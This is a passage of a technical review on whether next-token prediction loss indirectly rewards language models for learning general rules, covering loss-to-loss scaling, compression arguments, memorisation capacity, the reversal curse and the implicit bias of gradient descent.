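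The experiments provide only indirect evidence about unfamiliar prompts. For the grammar and the hidden Markov model, the downstream tasks used text from the same distribution as the pretraining text, and Liu and colleagues left systematic out-of-distribution tests for later work. The downstream tasks also involved further training, so the result resembles the two multipliers with equal products w · v, which give the same answers but learn at different speeds. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the optimiser's bias towards flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and prove a theorem that supports this explanation.

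### How well loss predicts performance in practice

After these experiments, one might expect the loss to be a poor guide to anything outside the training distribution. In practice it is a good one. Researchers have found that when they train a series of language models with increasing amounts of computation, the models' losses on one dataset closely predict their losses on another. This is called loss-to-loss scaling. If L_A and L_B are the losses on datasets A and B, the relationship has the form

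L_B − E_B = K · (L_A − E_A)^κ,

where K, κ, E_A and E_B are constants that researchers fit to the data. E_A and E_B are the levels at which the fitted curve bottoms out. Suppose that E_A is 2, E_B is 2.5, K is 2 and κ is 1. When the loss on A falls from 3 to 2.5, the formula predicts that the loss on B will fall from 4.5 to 3.5.

Relationships of this form connect training loss to loss on test sets from other distributions, and losses on two test sets to each other. They also connect the training losses of models trained on different data with the same amount of computation. They hold for very different pretraining datasets, including some containing only code and others with no code. They have also given good predictions for models trained with 20 times the computation of any model used to fit the curves.

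Later comparisons found that pretraining data affects these curves far more than architecture or optimiser does. Two models with different architectures but the same data and training loss usually have similar losses on other datasets. Either common architectures have similar biases about unfamiliar text, or the differences between their biases matter too rarely to affect average loss.

Loss predicts accuracy on specific tasks less reliably. In one test, researchers used small models to predict the loss of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on each task, then used that loss to predict their accuracy. The accuracy predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks but off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. A reanalysis of published results found a predictable relationship between pretraining loss and task performance in only 39% of cases, and small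 changes to the experimental setting could alter the relationship completely.

### What the labs' own measurements add

The strongest claims for the loss come from OpenAI, where Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore proposes using the loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain, analysing OpenAI's figures, date the start of the recent steep decline to February 2026.

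In the same figures, the loss was a poor guide to progress for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (the stages after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. He also cautions that OpenAI's held-out dataset is small and that the curve may not be corrected for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

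*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic that Kaplan gave in reply to Pachocki. They compare each model's pretraining loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that the loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

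These comparisons address a different question from the laboratory experiments, although they look like larger versions of them. The loss refers to each model before reinforcement learning, while the score refers to the finished product. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore reflects what OpenAI did after pretraining, and is not evidence that two pretrained models with the same loss extrapolate differently.

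Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve over time at the same loss. It fits a linear formula to 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's capability score from its loss before post-training and its release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. For a fixed loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over a similar period, so about half of that pace would remain if the loss stopped falling. The release date reflects everything besides loss that improved over time, including post-training, so the analysis does not show how much any one cause contributed to the 6.9 points.

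Ivanov's data also support loss-to-loss scaling. He measured the loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all published after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one generally did well on the others, so the loss can predict how well a model handles text from a later period, although most of that text presumably resembles older text.

### Why both findings can hold

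Loss-to-loss curves cover models with widely varying losses, from small ones that predict badly to large ones that predict well. Over such a range, a lower loss usually means that the model has learned more about language and the world, and much of this knowledge is useful elsewhere. The laboratory experiments instead compare models with the same loss, often the minimum. The overall trend can therefore be strong even if models with the same loss differ greatly. Liu and colleagues found that these differences were most prominent near the minimum, and in 2022 they considered it too computationally demanding to get models that close to it on real large-scale data.

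Average loss can also hide important differences in behaviour. Suppose the linear and hierarchical rules for forming questions predict different auxiliaries for one token in 100,000 in a test set. A model that gives the correct auxiliary a probability of 0.01 on those tokens then has an average loss only 0.000046 nats higher than one that gives it 0.99. Both models would appear to lie on the same loss-to-loss curve, although the first almost always gets these questions wrong.

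Real training data also settle many choices that the experiments deliberately left open. Li and colleagues removed every sentence in which the linear and hierarchical rules disagree. Ordinary English text contains such sentences, and a model that uses the wrong rule for them has a higher loss, so training directly rewards learning the hierarchical rule, even if only slightly. Broader training text extends this kind of direct incentive to more inputs, and a low loss is then better evidence of how the model behaves on them, although no training text covers every input.

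Ordinary models are also more alike than equal loss requires. Most developers use transformers and similar optimisers, and nobody sets out to make a commercial model extrapolate badly. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on text containing it, but could be extremely capable. Developers don't normally train such models, which is one reason loss is such a useful measure of ability. If they began to optimise for a particular loss figure, for instance to stay within a regulatory limit, past correlations between loss and ability might no longer hold.

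A strong correlation between losses on different datasets also doesn't establish that training rewards generalisation. Smooth loss-to-loss curves could come from an indirect incentive to learn general rules, or from a bias that the networks share toward rules that happen to work on other data. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary how hard it is for a network to memorise its training text instead of learning a rule.

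## How fresh data and limited capacity make the loss reward general rules

Memorising a passage lowers a model's loss only if the passage comes up again. Developers of large models usually remove many duplicates from their text and then train on most of it only once or a few times, so most batches contain text that is new to the model. The text also holds far more information than the parameters can store. These two facts are the best argument that next-token prediction indirectly rewards learning general rules.

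### Each batch as a test

Each training step computes the loss on a batch before updating the parameters. If the batch is a fresh sample from the training distribution P, it has not influenced the current parameters, so its average loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss. In single-pass training, the training curve therefore also measures how well the model predicts unseen text.

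Likewise, the gradient averaged over all the batches that P could produce equals the gradient of the expected loss. On a second pass through the same text, the algorithm instead follows the gradient of the loss on one fixed sample, and a network can lower that loss by memorising the sample.

A single training step can still store a detail specific to its batch. Suppose a step makes the model more likely to repeat a certain phone number and slightly better at matching verbs to their subjects. Both changes lower the loss on that batch, but only the second helps with the next one. Later batches repeatedly reinforce verb agreement and almost never the phone number, so the general improvement accumulates while the memorised detail tends to fade.

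### A training run as a compressed file

Adding up the losses before each update gives the length of a compressed copy of the training data. The method is prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to work by Dawid in 1984. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network, training program and random seed. The sender encodes the first batch using the untrained network's probabilities, which takes −log₂ of the batch's probability in bits. The receiver decodes it, and both then make the same training update. They encode the second batch with the updated network, and so on. If q₍ₜ₋₁₎ is the model just before step t, the total length is

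L_preq = Σ −log₂ q₍ₜ₋₁₎(batch t).

This is exactly the sum of the losses before each update, in bits. The sender never transmits parameters, yet at the end the receiver has both the data and the trained model.

Suppose a run has five batches of 1,000 tokens, with losses of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits per token. The losses add up to a code of 30,000 bits. A model that had a loss of 4 bits per token from the start would have needed only 20,000. The extra 10,000 bits are the area between the loss curve and its final level, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this area to estimate the description length of the final model. The area is small when a learner finds a simple rule quickly, and larger when it has to learn thousands of unrelated facts, because each fact adds extra bits.

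Deep networks can do very well by this measure. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) encoded the labels of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set. Writing out the labels directly takes about 199,000 bits, but prequential coding with a network that reached 99.5% test accuracy took 4,100 bits.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, for a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected number of extra bits is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. A short description in turn limits the error on new data, but this guarantee covers only data from the same distribution. In their experiments on two sets of small images, the extra bits and the gap between training and test error had a correlation above 0.9.

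In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a similar quantity to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power extracts from data. They argue that a network can reuse this structure on unfamiliar tasks. They also report that reordering the same data can improve out-of-distribution performance even when it worsens the training loss. They stress that their quantity measures information and does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

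### What the compression argument assumes

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, used compression in a 2023 talk to explain why learning from unlabelled data helps with other tasks. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Let X be a large body of text and Y the data for some task, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative. Up to a small constant,

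K(X, Y) ≤ K(X) + K(Y).

Compressing two datasets, X and Y, together saves space over compressing them separately only if they share structure, such as the way writers express approval. An ideal compressor finds all of this shared structure, so it extracts everything in X that helps to predict Y. Because next-token loss is a code length, a large network trained to predict text is a rough practical substitute for the ideal compressor.

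The argument depends heavily on how rough the substitute is. No program can compute K in general, and gradient descent searches only among the functions that one network can represent. The argument also needs X and Y to share structure. If they share none, even perfect compression of X doesn't help with Y. Researchers can partly test how much carries over by training models only on historical text and asking them about later events. Finally, the argument is about how short a description of Y could be *given* X, so it doesn't imply that a model trained only on X will answer prompts about Y correctly. The model may need further training, or examples in its prompt, to use the shared structure.

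The link between a short code and a simple rule needs some care too. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, start from the fact that the shortest description of a large dataset D consists of the process p that generated it and the data encoded with that process:

K(D) = K(p) − log₂ p(D).

A prequential code can come close to this length only if the learner soon predicts nearly as well as p, which favours learners that find simple rules. The length of the training program must also count, because a program that already contained a copy of D could otherwise encode it in almost no bits. This matters little for a network that starts from random parameters, because its training program is short compared with trillions of tokens.

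Each step of gradient descent lowers the loss on the current batch without taking account of the total over the training run, so gradient descent does not itself minimise the run's prequential code. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that training does directly minimise such a code for learning within a prompt. When a transformer predicts the 500th token of a document, the 499 earlier tokens serve as its training data, so the loss summed over the document is a prequential code for that document, with the network as the learner. Next-token prediction therefore directly rewards picking up patterns quickly from the context, at least the kinds of pattern in the training documents. In their experiments on artificial tasks, this kind of training led to much better generalisation than minimising training error alone, but the resulting learners could underfit and could fail on new kinds of task.

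### When the data no longer fit

A network with enough capacity could still memorise much of a corpus, so it matters how much each parameter can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this by training small GPT-style transformers on random text, which contains nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which gives 11 bits per token and 704 per sequence. The number of bits a model has memorised is the dataset's total information minus its length in bits after compression with the trained model.

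As the datasets grew, the amount the models memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of some 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

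Capacity estimates vary between studies, so 3.6 bits per parameter is not a universal constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 2 to 4 bits, with the lower figure coming from artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in another family of transformers. These measurements are lower limits on what the networks could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

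Even the highest estimate of a model's capacity is tiny compared with a modern corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. If general knowledge of language and the world left only one bit of each token unpredictable, the corpus would still contain about 520 times as much unpredictable information as the model can store. The model can memorise some passages, especially ones that recur often, but not most of its training text.

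The table of sums from the arithmetic example holds one million answers of about 11 bits each, or 11 million bits in total. By the same calculation, a network with fewer than roughly 3 million parameters could not store it.

Morris and colleagues trained models on datasets of deduplicated web text of different sizes. On small datasets, the models memorised nearly everything and could reproduce the rest of any training sequence from its first 32 tokens. A model's loss on new text rose as the dataset's size approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. With the largest datasets, the models completed training sequences correctly no more often than new ones, so their correct completions came from general knowledge of the text.

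Morris and colleagues propose that a model without room to store each item separately has to save space by sharing information between items, which leads to generalisation. The timing of the crossover supports this, but the experiment measures generalisation only to new text from the same source. Reaching capacity also does not determine which shared pattern the model will learn.

### How many tasks it takes

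In linear regression, researchers can calculate both the best memorising strategy and the best general one. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example had eight numbers and a target, which was a weighted sum of the numbers plus random noise. The eight weights defined the task and stayed the same throughout a sequence. The model had to use the earlier examples to predict each target, and the loss was the squared error.

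The researchers varied the number of different tasks in the training data. The memorising strategy compares the examples in the prompt with every training task and averages the tasks' predictions, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. The general strategy, ridge regression, estimates the task's coefficients from the examples and works for any task from the full range.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. The threshold was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training sequences per task made the model more like the memoriser below that threshold and more like ridge regression above it, where it solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

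The transformer's general strategy solved new tasks but had a slightly higher training loss than the memoriser, which is the best possible predictor for any finite set of training tasks. A model that reached the lowest possible training loss would have done worse on new tasks.

Lack of storage does not obviously explain the result. The weights for 2¹⁵ tasks total about 262,000 numbers. The main model had eight layers and a width of 128, which implies roughly 1.6 million parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold over 20 bits for every weight, though the network also needs parameters to carry out the comparison. Raventós and colleagues also compared the transformer with a memoriser whose stored tasks they had deliberately blurred, and the transformer still did better on new tasks. They suggest some implicit regularisation as an explanation. Adding weight decay lowered the threshold, while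 enlarging a small model raised it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the choice between the strategies as a trade of loss against complexity. After N training steps, their formula for the odds is

ln(odds of memorising) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. The constants γ and α set how quickly evidence from training builds up, and β sets how heavily complexity counts within ΔC.

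Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model uses the general strategy. Later, the lower loss from memorising can outweigh the complexity term, and the model switches to memorising. With invented values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.01 and ΔC = 5, the model switches after 250,000 steps. If more varied tasks double ΔC and leave ΔL unchanged, it switches after a million. Greater variety can therefore delay memorising beyond the end of any realistic training run.

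Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to the predictions of transformers trained on linear regression, classification, and predicting draws from urns of coloured balls. The formula tracked the shift between the two strategies with correlations of at least 0.98. Larger networks memorised more, as if complexity counted for less. In the urn task, even models trained on very varied data slowly shifted toward memorising. This contradicts the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, beyond the threshold, more training only strengthens the general strategy.

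The formula assumes a preference for simplicity, which Wurgaft and colleagues justify by earlier evidence about neural networks and do not derive from the loss. The indirect incentive here therefore depends on both the data and this preference. Memorising more varied data takes a more complex solution, but that discourages memorising only because the network or its training penalises complexity. Weight decay does so explicitly in some networks that generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

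### Facts in only one direction

The new tasks in the regression experiments came from the same range as the training tasks. Variety within that range rewarded learning a general method for weighted sums, but not learning about curves. Language has many similar gaps, where training on one kind of text does not reward learning another, and some of these gaps are between closely related sentences.

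One example is the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on statements of the form "X is Y's son" often fails to conclude that Y is X's parent. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" rewards predicting "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but not "Plato" after "Aristotle's teacher was". Well-known facts usually appear in both orders, so training directly rewards learning both.

Fine-tuning can now partly overcome this failure. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) adds a special kind of example to the fine-tuning data without reversing the facts themselves. A model with a billion parameters then succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks. The paper attributes the remaining failures to a hard-to-remove shortcut that the model can still learn.

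In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider weakness. They argue that when neural networks learn by changing their parameters, they mostly do not learn things that have no use at the time. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water, but when they were hungry or thirsty later, they went straight to the right places.

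The claim applies to networks that have every ability they need. Suppose a model was trained on a document followed by one question about it, and learned from other documents how to answer a second type of question. It could answer a question of the second type if the document were in its prompt. But this training will not, in general, store the document's information in a form that lets the model answer that question without the document. Similarly, models can reverse a fact in their prompt but not one from their training data.

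Lampinen and colleagues tested a remedy by giving models an "oracle" memory that put the relevant training examples back into the prompt. This improved performance on many of the tasks, provided that training had also taught the models to use information within a single example. The training examples therefore contained enough information, and the difficulty lay in how the parameters stored it. The researchers cite, as exceptions, studies in which models combined facts from separate training documents, though usually with low success rates.

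Limited capacity may make this problem worse. A network with little capacity is more likely to learn a general rule when the rule saves space, but for the same reason it is less likely to store a fact in an extra form that no training text uses.

### A rule that training misses

Next-token training can also fail to find a general rule that would clearly lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a simple path-finding task. Several separate paths of equal length lead from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The model must write the path from the centre to the goal.

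An easy solution is to follow the only path from the goal back to the centre and write it in reverse. But training uses teacher forcing, so the model receives the correct earlier steps when it predicts each new one. After the first step, it only has to find the connection that leads onward from the last point, and this shortcut doesn't require knowing the goal.

The shortcut works for every step except the first. With five paths, guessing the first step gives a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats per example, and the correct rule would remove all of it, so the loss directly rewards learning the rule. Bachmann and Nagarajan nevertheless found that transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, chose the right path on new graphs only about one time in five, which is no better than chance. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its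 end, whether or not it led to the goal.

The models had reached perfect accuracy on their 200,000 training graphs, so they must have memorised the first steps. Memorising them takes only about 464,000 bits, which would fit in about 130,000 parameters, based on Morris and colleagues' estimate of how many bits each parameter can store. Fresh graphs would make memorising useless. However, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025) reports that next-token training fails on the task even with enough data, and attributes the failure to optimisation.

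Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to the difficulty of learning the first step, which remains to be learned once the shortcut works. To get it right, the network must combine several operations, one for each step back from the goal. If any of them is wrong, the answer is usually wrong too, so partial progress barely lowers the loss. When they trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, each step became easy and the models learned the task. Training models to predict all the steps without seeing the earlier ones also worked on some of the simpler graphs.

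Later work has not settled whether ordinary training can succeed. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that standard transformers can represent the solution, but leaves open whether they can learn it through teacher forcing. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reached perfect test accuracy with five paths of length five by also training the model to predict the order of later tokens, while ordinary next-token prediction failed.

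The new graphs in these experiments came from the training distribution, so the task does not test extrapolation. The results are still a reason for caution about the indirect incentive in general, because a rule can be hard for gradient descent to find even if it is simple and lowers the loss.

### When the shortest rule is the wrong one

Even a learner that always found the shortest rule could extrapolate badly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, start from a standard theorem about such a learner. If a rule with a description of k bits fits n random training examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new examples from the same distribution is at most

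(k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.7%. For a 500-bit shortcut that fits the same examples, it is 0.35%. The theorem thus gives the shortcut a better guarantee than the intended rule, even if the shortcut fails completely outside the training distribution.

Yang, Li and colleagues tested this with nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), computed modulo 10. They compared two ways of using the same six-layer transformer. The chain-of-thought model reads a complete record of all the calculations so far. The recursive model reads only the part it is currently working on, and passes its result back when it has finished. A chain-of-thought model can represent everything the recursive one does, at little extra cost. The researchers trained both on records up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones:

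| Length of record, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. One shortcut made an intermediate result deep in the record always equal the final answer. The model scored 100% on new examples of this kind. When the two values no longer matched, it scored 7.0% and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced the answer, scored 87.3%.

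Yang, Li and colleagues conclude that wider coverage can make a wrong rule easier to learn. By coverage they mean the range of text a model can see and the range of rules it can express, not the variety of its training data. More varied data could have the opposite effect if it included cases where the wrong rule fails.

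## How gradient descent chooses among solutions with equal loss

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the path gradient descent takes through the parameters can determine which one a network learns. This implicit bias appears even in a model small enough to train by hand.

### Two weights and one example

Take a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is the input x = (1, 2) with the target y = 5, and its loss is half the squared error. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example perfectly, so the zero-loss solutions form a whole line. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the error times the matching input:

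gradient = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2).

Every step therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), however large the error is. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step takes the weights to (0.5, 1) and the next to (0.75, 1.5). The error halves each time, and the weights approach (1, 2). Starting from (4, 0), the weights can only take values of the form (4 + t, 2t), which predict 4 + 5t. That equals 5 when t = 0.2, so training ends at (4.2, 0.4).

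Both solutions have zero loss, but on the new input (2, −1) they predict 0 and 8, just as their starting weights did. Training moves the weights only along the training input (1, 2), which is at right angles to the new input, so each move adds a multiple of 2 − 2 = 0 to the new prediction. The prediction on the new input therefore depends only on the starting weights.

The argument extends to any linear model with more weights than examples. The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, and so is the total change in the weights. Let w₀ be the starting weights, w the solution that gradient descent reaches, and w + u any other solution. Both solutions give the same prediction on every training input, so u is at right angles to all of those inputs, and therefore also to w − w₀. By Pythagoras,

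|w + u − w₀|² = |w − w₀|² + |u|².

Gradient descent reaches the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. When it starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm, or length. In the example, (1, 2) has a squared length of 5 and (4.2, 0.4) has a squared length of 17.8.

A small norm is not always an advantage. If the true rule were y = 5x₁, the right answer for (2, −1) would be 10, and the longer solution's prediction would be much closer.

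The solution gradient descent reaches also depends on how the model encodes its weights. Suppose the designer writes each weight as a² − b² and starts a and b at the same tiny value. The model can still represent every linear function, but a weight now changes faster the larger it is. Because w₂ has twice the slope of w₁, it grows to its full size before w₁ has moved noticeably. Gradient descent then approaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which predicts −2.5 on (2, −1).

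### Classification

In classification with labels of +1 and −1, the usual loss for an example is ln(1 + e^(−label × score)), where the score is again a weighted sum of the inputs. Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow forever without reaching a minimum, and only their direction can converge.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if a linear boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the loss shrinks exponentially with its score. The examples nearest the boundary soon account for almost the entire gradient, so further training mostly moves the boundary away from them.

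The limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights, but training can take an impractically long time to approach it. If the training input is again (1, 2), but now with the label +1, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), which gives the new input (3, −2) a negative score. With a step size of 0.1, a million steps from starting weights of (0, 0) reduce the training loss to about 0.000002 and give (3, −2) a score of −2.6. A million steps from (4, 0) reach the same training loss but give a score of +10.2, which turns negative only after roughly 10²⁸ steps. A theorem about the limit can therefore poorly predict how a model treats unfamiliar inputs after a realistic amount of training.

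### Next-token prediction in a linear model

Text differs from ordinary classification because the same context can precede several different tokens. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might precede "doctor" or "lawyer" but not "run". The paper's model represents each context by a fixed list of numbers and each token by an adjustable list. A token's score is the dot product of its list with the context's list.

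To reach the lowest possible loss on the training text, the model has to match the observed frequencies. If "doctor" follows a context twice as often as "lawyer", its score must be higher by their log-odds, ln 2 (about 0.69). Tokens that never follow the context need a probability of zero, which softmax only approaches as their scores fall towards minus infinity relative to the others.

Thrampoulidis's theorem assumes that the model can meet both requirements. After many steps of gradient descent, the matrix of token weights is then approximately

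W ≈ W* + R · W_mm,

where R grows without limit. The fixed matrix W* produces the correct log-odds among the observed tokens. W_mm solves a margin problem: it is the smallest matrix that, after every training context, gives all the observed tokens equal scores and puts them at least 1 ahead of every other token. The frequencies affect only W*. For given context vectors, W_mm depends only on which tokens appeared after which contexts.

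The theorem describes training contexts, but the same weights produce the predictions for new ones. Suppose the training text has two contexts, with vectors of length 1 at right angles. After one of them, "tea" follows 99% of the time and "milk" 1%. After the other, "juice" follows 99% of the time and "milk" 1%. The vector of a new context lies halfway between the two. For this context, the scores are

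- "tea" and "juice": 1.15 − R/6 each
- "milk": −2.30 + R/3.

While R is small, "tea" and "juice" lead. Once R passes about 6.9, "milk" overtakes them, because it is the only token that appeared after both training contexts. At that point the loss is about 0.0001 nats above its minimum. A model can therefore change its answer to an unseen prompt even when its training loss can barely fall any further.

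This account omits several features of real language models. Thrampoulidis keeps the context vectors fixed, but a real network learns them, and they determine which training contexts a new prompt resembles. The paper guarantees a perfect fit when the vectors have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, and no large language model comes close to meeting that condition. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent and unlimited passes over a fixed text. A model trained this way would give zero probability to good continuations that were missing from that text.

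Results for deeper networks are weaker. Theorists have proved that gradient descent approaches a stationary point of a margin problem in *homogeneous* networks, where multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Such a point may not even be a local optimum, and standard transformers are not homogeneous. For squared loss, theorists have shown that no useful function of the weights describes which solution gradient descent selects, even for a single ReLU neuron.

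### Minibatch noise and flat minima

The random choice of text for each batch adds noise to the gradient. This noise can itself bias training towards flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. The usual measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the parameters.

Very sharp minima are unstable even without noise. If the loss has curvature c along some direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − step size × c), so the distance grows whenever c is more than 2 divided by the step size. For the two equivalent models above that multiply their input by w · v, with an input of 1 and squared loss, the curvature at the minimum is the same w² + v² that determined how fast they learned. It is 2 for w = v = 1 and about 16 for w = 4, v = 0.25. With a step size of 0.2, the limit is 10, so training can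 settle at the first pair but not the second.

Gradient noise keeps the parameters moving around a minimum. This movement raises the loss more where the valley of equal-loss solutions is narrow, and on average it pushes the parameters towards wider parts. If a model fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero and the movement stops. This can happen with labelled pictures but not with ordinary text, because the next token is uncertain even for a perfect model.

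Suppose the next token is "tea" with probability 0.9 and "coffee" with probability 0.1, and the model predicts exactly these probabilities. When the next token is "tea", the slope of the loss with respect to the score of "tea" is −0.1. When it is "coffee", the slope is +0.9. The average slope is zero, but its variance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The curvature of the expected loss along this score is 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.09.

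Liu and colleagues, whose work on masked-word prediction showed that models with equal loss can differ on later tasks, prove that the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian at any minimum where the model's probabilities are correct. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. Their main theorem covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain form of gradient descent on random batches, when training starts at a global minimum and uses fresh data, and the step size η approaches zero. Over a number of steps proportional to 1/η², the parameters drift along the set of minima in the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian fastest. At η = 0.001 this takes millions of steps, and a batch of B examples makes the drift B times slower.

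The theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth surface at finite parameter values. Thrampoulidis's setting has no such surface, because tokens that never appear drive the weights to infinity. Thrampoulidis also objects that the earlier result behind the theorem covers only regression on single numbers and so does not apply to next-token prediction. Liu and colleagues justify using that result by the match between noise and curvature, which does hold for cross-entropy, so the dispute is over how widely the earlier result applies.

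A drift towards flat minima helps only if flat solutions generalise better. Liu and colleagues prove that they do in one artificial case, where a one-layer transformer learns to fill in a missing bracket in strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. One solution uses two neurons to compute the difference between the two totals. Another combines many random neurons whose contributions largely cancel out. Both predict the missing bracket perfectly, but the cancellation makes the second solution sharper.

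The later task is to count the difference in completely random strings, most of which break the rule of the training language. If only the output layer of the flattest solution is refitted on n random strings, the model counts correctly on all such strings with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9% for n = 10. The proof uses squared loss. It also starts from the flattest solution, so it does not show that training would find that solution. In the team's experiments, the flatter of two models with equal loss did better on a later task, but those models were trained with a different optimiser from the one in the theorem.

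Direct tests in realistic training give less support to the idea that noise helps. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared batch sizes on image and language data. When training passed over the data only once, as it roughly does for large language models, small batches brought no benefit from implicit bias. Their only advantage was that each step took less computation. Liu and colleagues' theorem describes training after the loss has reached its minimum, and large models usually stop training long before that.

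### Unpredictable tokens as a source of noise

Text contains another kind of noise, which does not depend on batch size. In a collection of questions and answers, nobody can predict the question from what comes before it, yet next-token prediction includes every word of it in the loss. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (Lin, Zhang and Xu, 2025) compared next-token prediction with training on the answers alone, using GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters, trained from scratch.

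On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles with true-or-false answers, the models trained on every token eventually reached 100% accuracy, while those trained only on answers stalled at around 80%. On one-step questions absent from the training set, the models trained on every token scored nearly 100% and the others about 70%. The advantage mostly disappeared on text classification, which needs less reasoning. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model that already had ordinary pretraining, training on answers alone was much faster than training on every token.

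They attribute the improvement to a regularising effect of noise. In the logic puzzles, though, the network may also improve because predicting the facts and questions helps it learn how the puzzles work. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by surrounding the task with random tokens, from which the network can't learn anything useful.

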